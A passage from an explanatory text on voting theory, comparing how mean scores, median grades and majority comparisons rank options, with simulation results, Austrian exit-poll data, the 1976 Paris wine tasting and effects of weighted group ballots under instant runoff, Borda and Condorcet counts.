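With only two options and no ties, at least two of the three methods must agree, but any one of them can differ from the other two. Brams and Potthoff give a five-voter example in which the mean differs. *Small elections comparing Majority Judgement, Range Voting and Condorcet winners*, a blog post (MacIver, 2016), gives a three-voter election in which the median differs. In the three-member example above, the majority comparison differs.

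| Scores for X and Y | Higher mean | Higher median | Majority winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1), (0, 1) | X | Y | Y |
| (3, 4), (3, 2), (0, 1) | Y | X | Y |
| (4, 5), (6, 7), (9, 0) | X | X | Y |

Three different winners therefore require at least three options, which is the number in the nine-member example.

MacIver concludes that the methods are "fairly orthogonal", meaning that the ranking from one is little help in predicting the rankings from the others. Constructed examples prove that the methods can disagree, but they can't establish this conclusion, because how often the methods disagree depends on the scores people actually give.

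### When the methods must agree

A lopsided majority forces the mean to agree with it. Suppose *W* members score X higher, *L* members score Y higher, and nobody puts more than *K* points between the two. If all scores are whole numbers, each of the *W* members adds at least one point to X's lead, and each of the *L* members takes away at most *K*. X therefore has the higher mean whenever

*W* > *K* × *L*

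The mean is certain to agree with the majority if the majority is more than two to one among the members with a preference on a scale of 0 to 2, or more than ten to one on a scale of 0 to 10. C's 3–2 win over A falls short of two to one, so the mean could still favor A. In MacIver's election, nobody puts more than one point between the candidates, so *K* is 1 and any majority is enough. Y beats X by two voters to one and by seven points to six, although X has the higher median.

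Another condition covers all three methods at once. It uses the standard deviation, which measures how widely an option's scores spread around their mean. X must rank above Y by every method if

mean(X) − mean(Y) > SD(X) + SD(Y)

The three methods always agree on the order of two options if the gap between their means is larger than the sum of their standard deviations. A median is never more than one standard deviation from the mean, so the option with the higher mean must also have the higher median. The mean of the differences between each person's two scores is also larger than the standard deviation of those differences, so more than half of the group must score that option higher. For example, if two options have means of 8 and 4 and standard deviations of 1.5, the gap of 4 exceeds the sum of 3, and all three methods rank the first option higher.

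This test is strict, and options that fail it often come out in the same order anyway. But the nine-member example fails it by a wide margin, because A's mean is only 0.11 above B's and their standard deviations add up to about 1.41.

If no member scores Y above X, no method can put Y ahead, though the medians may tie. But a single dissenter can reverse the median order, as in Laslier's example of 100 voters against one.

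If X's sorted scores match or exceed Y's at every position, neither the mean nor the median can favour Y. A majority comparison still can, because it depends on which member gave which score, and the sorted lists don't show that. Balinski and Laraki's domination paradox is an example.

### Scores with only two values

The mean, the median, majority comparisons and the Borda count all agree when members can give only a 0 or a 1. For the mean and majority comparisons, this follows from *K* being 1. Brams and Potthoff prove it separately for the median and the Borda count.

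For the median, the proof relies on majority judgment's tie-break, which removes one median score from each tied option until their medians differ. Two tied options lose the same score at each step, so the one that started with more 1s always has more 1s left and ends up with the higher median.

For the Borda count, suppose a ballot gives 0 to *k* of the *c* options and 1 to the rest. The options with a 0 tie for the bottom *k* places and get (*k* − 1)/2 points each, while those with a 1 get (*c* + *k* − 1)/2. The difference is *c*/2, whatever *k* is. Each option's Borda total is therefore *c*/2 times its number of 1s, plus a constant that is the same for all options, so Borda points rank the options in the same order as the number of 1s.

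Rescaling turned the nine-member example into a case of this kind, so all four methods then give C, A, B. The methods originally disagreed only because two members had put two points between their options and seven had put one.

Rescaling doesn't always remove disagreement. A member who scores three options at 2, 1 and 0 already uses the whole scale, so rescaling leaves the 1 unchanged.

Brams and Potthoff treat the two-grade result as an argument for approval voting, since a group that allows only two grades never has to choose between the mean and the majority. But the members then have to decide whether to approve of the options they find middling, and that decision can matter just as much as the choice of method. In the cycle among nine members described earlier, each member gave one option a 1. If everyone approves only of their favourite, C wins with four approvals. If the four members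 who favour C also approve of A, A wins with six. If instead the two members who favour A also approve of B, B wins with five.

Instant runoff can still pick a different winner. Brams and Potthoff give an example with 27 voters.

| Candidates approved | Voters |
|---|---|
| A only | 2 |
| A and B | 6 |
| A and C | 6 |
| B only | 7 |
| C only | 6 |

A has 14 approvals, B has 13 and C has 12, so A wins by mean, median, majority comparisons and Borda count. Instant runoff elects B instead. A ballot with two joint favourites counts as half a first place for each, which gives A eight first places, B ten and C nine. A has the fewest and is eliminated, and B then beats C by 13 to 12.

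### How often random scores disagree

Disagreement becomes possible once members can use three or more grades. Brams and Potthoff estimated how often it would occur if people scored at random, with every voter equally likely to give each available grade to each option. They ran 10,000 simulated trials for each combination of options, voters and grades, and counted how often the winner by mean differed from the winner by majority comparisons. When several options tied or formed a cycle at the top, they treated them all as joint winners and counted any difference between the two sets of winners as a disagreement.

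With three grades, the results were as follows.

| Voters | 3 options | 5 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 33% | 45% |
| 6 | 26% | 38% | 51% |
| 9 | 27% | 38% | 49% |
| 25 | 25% | 34% | 46% |
| 50 | 23% | 33% | 43% |

The methods disagree more often when there are more options, because more rivals are close enough to the top to overtake the leader. The number of voters matters less. Disagreement peaks somewhere between five and nine voters, then declines slowly. The simulation's sampling error is small. For three voters, three options and three grades, it gave a disagreement rate of 22.2%, and Brams and Potthoff found an exact rate of 21.9% by checking all 19,683 possible sets of scores.

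Adding grades increases disagreement further, with most of the increase between three grades and five.

| Grades | 3 options, 9 voters | 3 options, 25 voters | 5 options, 6 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 25% | 38% |
| 5 | 34% | 31% | 50% |
| 7 | 36% | 33% | 53% |
| 9 | 36% | 34% | 56% |

The derivation at the start of this section explains the levelling off. The mean adds up the differences and the majority comparison adds up their signs, so what matters is how closely a difference and its sign are correlated. For two options and random whole-number scores with *g* possible values, the correlation *r* is given by

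*r*² = 2(*g* + 1) / (3*g*)

In a large group with random scores, the two totals then have opposite signs with probability arccos(*r*)/π. With two grades, *r* is 1 and the probability is zero. A longer scale makes opposite signs more likely because a strong preference can outweigh more weak ones. The probability is 11% with three grades, 15% with five and 17% with nine, but it stays below 20% however fine the scale.

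Brams and Potthoff also tried requiring every voter to give at least one option the top grade and at least one the bottom grade. This should have reduced disagreement sharply if unequal use of the scale were the main cause, but the rate usually fell by less than a tenth. For three voters, three options and three grades, the exact rate fell from 21.9% to 19.8%. Most of the disagreement between random ballots comes from scores in the middle of the scale. The nine-member example happens to lose those scores when the group rescales it.

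The paper is less clear about how often the median disagrees with the other two methods. For nine voters, three options and three grades, Brams and Potthoff put the chance that the sets of mean, majority and median winners "are not identical" at 11%. But the mean and majority sets alone differ 27% of the time, so the 11% must be the chance that all three sets differ from one another. Even then, the sets may share winners. A different winner under each method, as in the nine-member example, is much rarer. Brams and Potthoff checked all 19,683 ways in which blocs of two, three and four voters could score three options from 0 to 2, and found only this example and versions of it with the options renamed. Three names can be assigned in six ways, so this happens in six of the 19,683 cases, or about one in 3,300.

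### Why random scores overstate disagreement

Brams and Potthoff say that their figures are almost surely too high for actual elections. One reason is that random scores make every option equally good on average, so every contest is close to a tie. In real groups, some options are more popular than others. Suppose voters on a scale of 0 to 2 score X higher than Y by 0.3 points on average, with the same spread as random scores, and more of them prefer X than prefer Y. Among nine voters, the random error in the average difference is about 0.38 points, so chance can easily give Y the higher mean. Among 900 voters, the error is about 0.04 points, and the mean and majority comparisons will both almost certainly put X first.

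Real voters also share opinions. Six parties can be ranked in 720 ways without ties, but the 937 Austrian voters in the exit poll described below used only 227 of these rankings. If they had picked rankings at random, about 500 would have occurred. When people's opinions follow a common pattern, such as a line from left to right, majority comparisons seldom form cycles. Barbaro and Kurella found a cycle at the top in only one of 253 national elections.

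Finally, the simulation counts some disagreements that a group would hardly notice. With three options and nine grades, the disagreement rate was 33% for three voters and 36% for nine, but 45% for four. Four voters can easily split two to two between a pair of options, while their mean scores on a nine-point scale are much less likely to tie. The majority comparisons then give joint winners where the mean gives only one, and the simulation records a disagreement even if the mean's winner is one of the joint winners.

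The methods can still disagree in large groups. In an earlier example, five members preferred X by one point and four preferred Y by ten, so X won by majority and Y won by mean. A million voters divided in the same way would produce the same disagreement, because it comes from their opinions and not from chance. In real elections, the methods should therefore disagree mostly about options that are nearly tied and options that some voters like or dislike far more strongly than others do.

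Brams and Potthoff suggest that it would probably have affected the 1977 Democratic primary for mayor of New York, in which five candidates won more than 10% each and Ed Koch led Mario Cuomo by 19.8% to 18.7%. Their guess is reasonable, but we can't tell from a count of first choices how voters would have scored the other candidates. Testing it requires data in which the same people both score and rank the candidates.

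### Two elections in Styria

*An Analysis of the Styrian Parliamentary Elections in 2015 and 2019* (Klamler, 2024) uses exit polls from these regional elections in Austria to rank the parties under each method.

In November 2019, researchers surveyed 937 people as they left nine polling stations in Graz. The questionnaire asked them to rank the six parties, say which ones they approved of, mark each as acceptable, neutral or unacceptable, and score each from −20 to +20. Supporters of left-wing and liberal parties were more willing to take part, so the researchers weighted the answers to match the official results at those polling stations. They then applied nine voting methods.

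The parties were the Greens, the conservative ÖVP, the social democratic SPÖ, the right-wing FPÖ, the communist KPÖ and the liberal NEOS.

| Method | Order |
|---|---|
| First choices; two-round runoff; instant runoff | Greens, ÖVP, SPÖ, FPÖ, KPÖ, NEOS |
| Majority comparisons | Greens, NEOS, SPÖ, ÖVP, KPÖ, FPÖ |
| Mean, −20 to +20 | Greens, NEOS, KPÖ, SPÖ, ÖVP, FPÖ |
| Mean, −1 to +1 | Greens, NEOS, ÖVP, SPÖ, KPÖ, FPÖ |
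| Approval voting | Greens, NEOS, KPÖ, ÖVP, SPÖ, FPÖ |
| Borda count | Greens, ÖVP, SPÖ, NEOS, KPÖ, FPÖ |
| Fewest last places | ÖVP, SPÖ, NEOS, Greens, KPÖ, FPÖ |

The Greens came first under eight of the nine methods. The exception was a crude method that counts only how many voters ranked each party last. Below first place, the methods produced seven different orders. NEOS's position varied most. It had the fewest first choices of any party but came second by majority comparisons, by approval and by mean on both scales.

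The majority order and the mean order on the 41-grade scale have the same top two parties and the same party last. They disagree on only two of the 15 pairs among the six parties, because the KPÖ is above the SPÖ and the ÖVP by mean but below them by majority. Moving from the three-grade scale to the 41-grade scale reverses the mean order of all three pairs among the ÖVP, the SPÖ and the KPÖ, even though the same people answered both questions. For these parties, the choice of scale mattered more than the choice between the mean and the majority.

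Many of these margins were small. NEOS beat the SPÖ, the ÖVP and the KPÖ by less than three percentage points each, and 51.3% of voters preferred the SPÖ to the ÖVP. A slightly different sample could have reordered the parties under majority comparisons as much as changing the method did.

Part of the difference may also come from how voters answered rather than how the votes were counted. The majority order used voters' written rankings, while the mean order used their scores. Fewer than two-thirds of voters gave long-scale scores that were fully consistent with their rankings. Voters also used the long scale coarsely, with 82% of scores at multiples of five, including zero. A club that derives both orders from a single set of scores avoids this source of disagreement.

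The methods agreed even more in the 2015 poll, which covered 955 voters and eight parties, including two small ones, Team Stronach and the Pirate Party. All eight methods in Klamler's table ranked the SPÖ first and the ÖVP second. The majority order and the order by mean on the −20 to +20 scale disagreed on three of the 28 pairs of parties.

| Method | Order in 2015 |
|---|---|
| Majority comparisons | SPÖ, ÖVP, Greens, FPÖ, KPÖ, NEOS, Team Stronach, Pirates |
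| Mean, −20 to +20 | SPÖ, ÖVP, Greens, KPÖ, NEOS, FPÖ, Pirates, Team Stronach |

The researchers also tried majority judgment in 2015. It was the only method that changed the winner, though by a small margin, and its order differed more from the other methods' orders than those differed from each other. This result is consistent with the derivation, but one election is weak evidence. Unlike the median order, the mean and the majority comparison both depend on how each voter scores one party relative to another.

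An online survey about the same election gave similar results. In *Evaluative voting or classical voting rules*, Darmann, Grundner and Klamler (2019) repeatedly drew random samples from the survey's respondents to see how much the results depended on who had taken part. They report that the voting methods largely agreed and that majority cycles matter little in practice.

### Parties that divide opinion

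In 2015 the FPÖ placed fourth by majority comparisons but sixth by mean. The researchers classify it as a polarising party, meaning large groups of voters strongly like it and other large groups strongly dislike it. They classify NEOS and the KPÖ as medium parties, which many voters find acceptable and few feel strongly about. The KPÖ ranked higher by mean than by majority comparisons in both years.

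A polarising option does badly under the mean only if dislike of it is stronger than enthusiasm for it. In an invented example from Klamler, 15 voters score five candidates from −20 to +20. Five voters give candidate A 20 points, and the other ten give it between −4 and −10 and rank it last. A loses every majority comparison by ten to five, and its median of −5 is the lowest of any candidate. Yet it has the highest mean, because its supporters give it 100 points in total and its opponents −59. Each of the other four candidates wins under at least one of the other methods in the example.

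Real voters in Styria scored parties differently from those in the example. In 2019, about two-thirds of the people who ranked the FPÖ or the ÖVP last gave it −20, the lowest possible score, while only between a third and a half of voters gave their favourite party the maximum of +20. The mean order reflects this greater intensity of dislike than of support.

The 2012 experiment in France found a similar contrast between scoring and the official two-round system. The two-round system favoured what the researchers call exclusive candidates, who arouse strong feelings, while scoring favoured inclusive ones, who have some support from a wide range of voters. Marine Le Pen came third in the official first round but fifth or eighth by mean score, depending on the scale. According to the researchers, the results differ because scoring lets people support several candidates and the two-round system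 encourages tactical voting.

This contrast is between scores and first choices, so it doesn't measure disagreement between the mean and the majority. The distinction seems important in the Styrian table, where the 2019 order by first choices disagreed with the majority order on six of 15 pairs, while the order by mean on the long scale disagreed with it on two. Studies that include first-choice voting will therefore tend to report more disagreement than a group would find between the mean and majority comparisons alone.

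Lachat and Laslier (2024), in *Alternatives to plurality rule for single-winner elections*, extend the comparison to many countries. They use the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, the surveys that Barbaro and Kurella searched for cycles, and treat people's ratings of parties as measures of how much they would like each one to win. From these ratings they simulate results under first-past-the-post, two-round voting, instant runoff, approval voting, majority judgment and scoring. They analyse how often the methods pick different winners and whether the differences depend on features of a country's politics, such as how many parties compete, how far apart they are ideologically and how much their supporters dislike one another. They did the study because researchers had proved a great deal about the methods' formal properties but knew "surprisingly little" about how often the results differ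 in normal elections. Barbaro (2024) cites their findings as the most recent evidence that different methods produce a variety of outcomes. These findings need not contradict the consensus in Styria, since first-past-the-post is among the methods they compare.

### The same winner, a different order

In Styria, the mean and majority comparisons chose the same winning party in both 2015 and 2019, but their full rankings differed. The two orders agreed on 89% of pairs of parties in 2015 and 87% in 2019. A group that has to submit a whole ranking will therefore probably see more differences between the two methods than a group that only needs a winner.

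*How should we aggregate ratings?* (2024) reports a similar figure for a set of real ratings, where the order by average rating matched the majority winner in 85.5% of pairs. The researchers also tried an estimate that adjusts for how each user uses the scale. Its ranking differed from the plain average's by 11% on average but was no closer to the majority's, which it matched in 85.2% of pairs.

Some of the remaining 15% may come from differences in which users were counted, rather than from the difference between means and majorities. A majority comparison counted only users who had rated both items, whereas an item's average can also include users who never rated the other item. Agreement might be higher in a group whose members all score every item.

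The same experiment included the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which estimates a strength for each item from which items beat which. Its ranking matched the majority in only 49.8% of pairs, no better than a random order. The paper suggests that the model may be unsuitable for numerical ratings. The model may also have had too little data, since it did no better than chance on the comparisons it was built from. The result is therefore a weak reason to distrust majority comparisons themselves.

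At 85% agreement, two methods would order six or seven of the 45 pairs among ten options differently, even if both put the same option first. Random scores on a 41-point scale would give about 81% agreement in a large group. Agreement is only slightly higher in real electorates, and the difference is mostly at the top and bottom of the order. Popular and unpopular options are far enough from the rest that every method puts them there. The options in the middle are often nearly level, so a change of method can easily reorder them.

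### Judges' marks and judges' rankings

Contests with a small panel of judges resemble a club of nine more than a national survey. For decades, figure skating used judges' marks only to work out each judge's ranking of the skaters, and then combined the rankings. *Aggregation of rankings in figure skating* compares four rules on 30 Olympic competitions: the one in use until 1998, the one that replaced it, the Borda count and Kemeny's method. The choice of rule had a real effect on the final rankings. The data also contained 19 majority cycles, one involving nine skaters. Such cycles almost never appear among thousands of voters, but they are evidently quite common when a few judges compare many competitors of similar ability.

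The most famous case of marks and rankings giving different winners is the Judgment of Paris, a blind wine tasting held in Paris in 1976. Nine French judges marked ten red wines, four from Bordeaux and six from California, on a scale of 0 to 20. When the organisers added up the marks, a Californian wine, the 1973 Stag's Leap Cabernet Sauvignon, came first, followed by Château Mouton-Rothschild and then Château Haut-Brion.

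*Tracking the wines of the Judgment of Paris over time* (Gergaud, Ginsburgh and Moreno-Ternero, 2022) reviews the arguments that followed. Ashenfelter and Quandt objected in 1999 that adding marks gives more influence to judges who spread their marks widely, and said the judges should have ranked the wines instead. Using rankings changed the order slightly but left Stag's Leap in first place. In 2009, Hulkower applied the Borda count to the nine judges' marks and found that Haut-Brion would have won.

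The choice of judges mattered as much as the choice of method. The two organisers, Steven Spurrier and Patricia Gallagher, also marked the wines, but their marks didn't count. If they had, Stag's Leap would have won under the Borda count too. On marks, Stag's Leap beat Mouton-Rothschild by an average of only a sixth of a point per judge on a 20-point scale. Gergaud and colleagues point out that the two wines would have tied if one judge, Christian Vannequé, had given Stag's Leap 15 instead of 16.5.

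Gergaud and colleagues looked for outside evidence of the wines' quality by collecting experts' ratings of later vintages and comparing each wine with its region's average for the same year. Haut-Brion came first of the ten and Stag's Leap eighth. They conclude that either the judges overrated the 1973 Stag's Leap or 1973 was an unusually good year for that winery. The later ratings fit Hulkower's result better than the official one, but they are for different vintages, so they can't show which method ranked the wines correctly on the day.

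## Casting the group's ranking in an election

The nine members have three possible group rankings, with A first by mean, B first by median and C first by majority comparisons. In the federation's election, their delegate may cast one of these rankings with the weight of all nine members, or each member may cast a separate ballot.

Weighted ballots are common. Shareholders have as many votes as shares, and on the International Monetary Fund's Executive Board, seventeen directors each cast the combined votes of a group of countries. Kurz, Mayer and Napel (2019), in *Influence in Weighted Committees*, define a weighted vote as an ordinary count in which each group's ranking appears as many times as the group has votes, so one ballot with a weight of nine counts the same as nine identical ballots.

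### One ballot with the weight of nine

Suppose 24 people outside the group also vote. Eight rank A, B, C; eight rank B, C, A; and eight rank C, A, B. Among these 24, each option gets eight first places and 24 Borda points. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 16–8, so the majority comparisons form a cycle.

B and C tie for second place in the mean order. The delegate can put C ahead because members prefer C to B by 4–2. The median order, with majority judgment's tie-break, is B, C, A. The group's nine votes bring the total to 33, so a majority is 17.

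| Group ballot | First places (A, B, C) | Borda points (A, B, C) | Majority comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B (mean) | 17, 8, 8 | 42, 24, 33 | A beats C 17–16 and B 25–8; C beats B 17–16 |
| B, C, A (median) | 8, 17, 8 | 24, 42, 33 | B beats C 25–8 and A 17–16; C beats A 25–8 |
| C, A, B (majority) | 8, 8, 17 | 33, 24, 42 | C beats A 25–8 and B 17–16; A beats B 25–8 |

Whichever option the group ranks first gets 17 of the 33 first-place votes, a majority, so it wins instant runoff in the first round. It also wins the Borda count and beats both rivals one on one. The way the group combines its nine score sheets therefore decides the election, but only because the other voters are perfectly balanced.

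### Nine separate ballots

If the members vote separately, each casts the ranking that follows from their own scores. Each of the nine rankings has two options tied for first place. Suppose the count gives half a vote to each tied option.

| Voters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 outside the group | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 members with A and B tied | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 members with B and C tied | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
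| 4 members with A and C tied | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| First round | 11 | 10.5 | 11.5 |
| Last round | 12 | – | 21 |

B has the fewest votes and drops out. Its eight outside ballots go to C. The ballots of the two members who tied A and B now count fully for A, and those of the three who tied B and C count fully for C. C wins 21–12.

C also wins the Borda count. Each option has 24 points from outside the group, and the members' ballots add 9 for A, 7.5 for B and 10.5 for C, for totals of 33, 31.5 and 34.5.

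The majority comparisons still form a cycle:

| Comparison | Outside voters | Members | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 16–8 | 4–3 | A wins 20–11 |
| B and C | 16–8 | 2–4 | B wins 18–12 |
| C and A | 16–8 | 3–2 | C wins 19–10 |

B's win over C is the weakest, whether measured by votes or by margin. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method both discard it, which gives the ranking C, A, B.

C therefore wins under all three kinds of count if the members vote separately, but any of the three options can win if they cast a group ballot. The members' 3–2 preference for C over A adds one vote to C's margin over A when they vote separately, and nine when they cast a group ballot that puts C above A.

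This extra influence gives groups a reason to vote as a bloc. In *The Winner-Take-All Dilemma*, Kikuchi and Koriyama (2022) study votes between two options, where each group decides in advance how to divide its weight. They prove that a group does best for its members, on average, by giving all its weight to the option most of them prefer, whatever the other groups do. But if every group does this, and none has half the total weight, they are all worse off than they would be under some other division of the weights. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is hard to escape. All but two American states give all their electoral votes to the statewide winner, and Colorado's voters rejected a proportional split in 2004, with 34.1% in favour.

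The nine members benefit less than their increase in power suggests. Their scores total 11 points for A and 10 each for B and C. Casting the mean order elects A instead of C, which raises their total by one point. Casting the median order elects B, which leaves their total unchanged and gives four members an option they scored at 0.

### What each count takes from a ballot

The lower places on the group's ballot could not affect who won that election, because the group's first choice had a majority on the first count. In most elections they can affect the result, and how they do so depends on the counting method.

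Under instant runoff, a ballot counts toward a lower-ranked option only after every option above it has been eliminated. Under the Borda count, swapping two neighbouring options on a ballot with a weight of nine moves nine points from one to the other. Under a Condorcet method, the same swap moves nine votes from one to the other in the comparison between those two options and changes no other comparison.

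Kurz and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hiring committee example that has three groups and five candidates, here called P, Q, R, S and T.

| Votes | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6 | P, S, T, R, Q |
| 5 | Q, R, S, T, P |
| 3 | R, T, S, Q, P |

P has the most first places. Under instant runoff, S and T drop out because they have no first places, then R drops out, and Q beats P by 8–6. S wins the Borda count with 34 points to R's 33. R beats every other candidate one on one. Now suppose the group with six votes mistakenly swapped two neighbouring candidates when deriving its order.

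| Ballot of the six-vote group | Instant runoff | Borda | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, S, T, R, Q (correct) | Q | S | R |
| S, P, T, R, Q | S | S | R |
| P, T, S, R, Q | Q | R | R |
| P, S, R, T, Q | Q | R | R |
| P, S, T, Q, R | Q | S | None |

Each mistake changes the result of only one of the three counts. A mistake at the top changes the instant-runoff winner, and mistakes in the middle change the Borda winner. Swapping the last two candidates lets Q beat R, which creates a cycle. The pattern won't be this neat in every election, but it suggests where a group should check its work. For instant runoff, the group should check its first choice most carefully, then the order of the options likely to survive longest. For a Borda count, the whole order matters. For a Condorcet method, the group should concentrate on pairs that are close among the other voters, wherever they fall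 on its ballot.

As the Styrian polls showed, the mean and majority orders tend to differ in the middle ranks. The choice between them therefore matters less for a group whose first choice is likely to reach the last round of an instant runoff than for a group facing a Borda count.

In *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners*, Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues (2022) used simulations to compare how well different counting methods withstand random mistakes. They generated elections with 100 voters and ten candidates, then randomly swapped neighbouring candidates on every ballot. When the original ballots were completely random, the winner's chance of winning again fell below half after about 4.5 swaps per ballot under instant runoff, and after about nine under the Borda count and Copeland's method, which elects the candidate with the best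 record in majority comparisons. These mistakes were independent, so many cancelled out, whereas a mistake on a group ballot counts nine times in the same direction.

The count also affects how much a group's weight is worth. Kurz and colleagues calculated how often a random change in one group's ranking would change the winner, on a scale where a group that decides alone scores 1. With three candidates, all rankings equally likely and groups of six, five and three votes, the results were:

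| Count | 6 votes | 5 votes | 3 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Runoff between the top two | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Copeland | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

With three candidates, a runoff between the top two works the same way as instant runoff. Under Copeland's method, the three-vote group has as much influence as the six-vote group because any two groups together have a majority in every comparison. Under the Borda count, every extra vote adds points. In *Weighted Committee Games*, Kurz, Mayer and Napel (2017) find that Borda results can be much more sensitive to weights than results from counting first places or from Copeland's method.

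### Ballots that don't allow ties

Most public elections do not accept tied places. In many American cities and states, officials count a ballot down to the first shared place and ignore the rest (Delemazure and Peters, 2024, *Generalizing Instant Runoff Voting to Allow Indifferences*). A ballot with A first and B and C tied for second would count for A, but the group would lose all nine votes if A dropped out. In Scotland's 2017 local elections, officials rejected 1.6% of ballots because they had more than one first choice.

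A tie in a group's order is usually easy to break. The group can use the majority comparison between the tied options, as the delegate did above, if it agrees on this rule before anyone sees the scores. If the group fills in nine ballots that need not match, it can also rank B second on five and C second on four, so that B leads C by only one vote.

Ties on the members' own ballots are more serious here because they are all for first place. If every member broke the tie alphabetically, A would have 14 first places, B 11 and C 8. C would drop out and A would beat B by 22–11. In reverse alphabetical order, A would have 8, B 10 and C 15. A would drop out and B would beat C by 18–15. C wins when the count splits tied votes, so each of the three candidates can win under some way of handling ties. If each member tossed a coin, C would win about 45% of the time, B 31% and A 23%. The members should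 decide which of their two favourites they prefer, because otherwise the tie-breaking rule may determine the winner.

### Two ways to count tied first places

Some organisations, such as the John Muir Trust and the London Mathematical Society, do accept tied places in elections that use the single transferable vote, a version of instant runoff that fills several seats. They split a vote equally among the options tied at the top of a ballot. Delemazure and Peters propose giving each of those options a full vote instead, in both instant runoff and the single transferable vote. In the 33-voter election, full votes produce first-round totals of 14, 13 and 15, and C then beats A by 23–14, so the winner is the same.

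The winner changes in Brams and Potthoff's election with 27 voters and only two grades, described in the previous section. A wins there by every other method, with 28.5 Borda points to B's 27 and C's 25.5, and beats B 8–7 and C 8–6 one-on-one.

| Option | First round, votes split | First round, full votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 14 |
| B | 10 | 13 |
| C | 9 | 12 |

Twelve of A's 14 supporters also approve of another option, so A loses six votes to splitting, while each rival loses only three. A drops out and B wins. If two of the six voters who tied A with C had put A first, C would have dropped out instead and A would have beaten B by 14–13.

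With full votes, C drops out first and A beats B by 20–19. With only two grades, this version always elects the option with the most approvals. Once all the options a voter approved have dropped out, that voter has no preference among the rest and gives each a full vote, which doesn't affect their order.

Delemazure and Peters prove that, with four or more options, the full-vote version is the only elimination rule based on points that keeps two valuable properties of instant runoff. First, adding near-copies of an option, which every voter places next to it, doesn't change whether that option or one of its copies wins. Second, if a majority of voters share a first choice, possibly tied with others, the winner is a first choice of at least one of them. The advantage of splitting is that every ballot counts as exactly one vote in every round. A group that submits tied ballots needs to know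 which version the election uses.

### Ballots with a limited number of places

American instant-runoff elections often let voters rank only three to five candidates. The 2013 election for mayor of Minneapolis had 35 named candidates, of whom voters could rank three. In the recount in VoteKit's *Elections* tutorial, Betsy Hodges wins only after all the other candidates have been eliminated one by one. A ballot that ranked three minor candidates would have had no effect on the last rounds.

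A group facing such a limit can put its favourites in the upper places and use the last place for whichever of the likely finalists it prefers. If its order is P, Q, R, S, T and the finalists will probably be S and T, it can cast P, Q, S. This keeps the listed options in the group's order, and the ballot will still count for S if P and Q drop out. Under a Condorcet method that places unlisted options below listed ones, the same ballot would count as a vote for S over R, so the group should normally list its top three in order.

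In elections to the Australian House of Representatives, by contrast, a ballot is invalid unless it ranks every candidate, and about a fifth of voters in 2022 had to rank ten or more. A group filling in such a ballot must break every tie, even among candidates that hardly any of its members have an opinion about.

### When groups decide first

If every voter belongs to a group and each group casts its whole weight for one option, an option that most voters oppose can win. *Election inversions, coalitions and proportional representation* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2011) reprints an example by the political scientist Hannu Nurmi. Three million voters elect 200 representatives, one for every 15,000 voters, and each representative follows the local majority on a yes-or-no question.

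| Constituencies | Yes voters in each | No voters in each | Representatives' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 | 7,000 | 8,000 | 167 No |
| 33 | 15,000 | 0 | 33 Yes |

About 55% of the voters say Yes, but the representatives vote No by 167 to 33. A narrow majority in a constituency has the same effect as a unanimous one, so the 7,000 Yes voters in each of the 167 constituencies have no effect on the result.

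Feix, Lepelley and colleagues (2002), in *The Probability of Conflicts in a U.S. Presidential Type Election*, calculated how often this would happen with two options and three large groups of equal size. The groups' decision contradicts the overall majority 16.2% of the time if every voter chooses at random, and 12.5% of the time if every level of support within a group is equally likely. As the number of groups grows, the risk rises to about 20% in an evenly divided electorate but falls if one option has a clear overall lead. They also found a real case around Caen in France, where left-wing lists won 54.3% of the votes in the 2001 local elections but only 26 of the 70 seats on the council that the area's 18 towns shared.

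*Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems* (2021) also shows that rearranging 15 voters into different groups of five can change the result. In its model of 2,025 voters, each with a 50.01% chance of choosing the better of two options, a two-stage vote is least accurate with 45 groups of 45. One group of 2,025, or 2,025 groups of one, is equivalent to a direct vote.

Under instant runoff, a candidate can win in each of two groups and still lose when the groups' ballots are combined. *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* (McCune and Wilson, 2025) shows this with the ballots from a 2022 Alaska Senate race, which Cathy Giessel won against Roger Holland and Roselynn Cacy. McCune and Wilson divided the ballots into two parts, and Holland won in both.

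| Ballots | Cacy | Giessel | Holland | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 486 | 624 | 504 | Holland beats Giessel, 737–735 |
| Part 2 | 5,035 | 5,029 | 5,031 | Holland beats Cacy, 6,887–6,337 |
| All | 5,521 | 5,653 | 5,535 | Giessel beats Holland, 7,883–5,953 |

Holland wins the second part because Giessel drops out there by two votes. McCune and Wilson chose the division to produce this result, and the parts don't correspond to any real groups of voters. This cannot happen under the Borda count, because an option with the most points in both parts also has the most in total. A federation that uses instant runoff therefore can't work out the overall winner from the winners in its clubs. It has to find out how many ballots in each club gave each ranking, add up those numbers across clubs, and run the count on the totals.

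## Checking how easily the ranking changes

Before a delegate casts a group's ballot, the group should know how little it would take to change the order on it. These checks run from simple arithmetic to simulation:

1. Work out the mean, median and majority orders.
2. Note the margin between each pair of neighbours in each order.
3. Find the smallest change by one member that reverses each pair.
4. Remove each member in turn.
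5. Rescale each member's scores.
6. Draw new groups at random from the members.
7. Add small random amounts to the scores.
8. Change the rules for ties and blanks.

### Margins and single changes

The margins in the nine-member example are small. A's total score is one point ahead. B's median is one grade above the others, and only a tie-break separates C from A. In the majority comparisons, C beats A 3–2 and A beats B 4–3.

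One member can unseat each winner. The table gives that member's scores for A, B and C before and after the change.

| Change by one member | Mean order | Median order | Majority order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, then B and C tied | B, C, A | C, A, B |
| (1, 0, 1) to (1, 2, 1) | B, A, C | B, C, A | B and C tied, then A |
| (1, 2, 2) to (1, 0, 2) | A, C, B | C, A, B | C, A, B |
| (1, 2, 2) to (2, 2, 1) | A, B, C | B, A, C | A, C, B |

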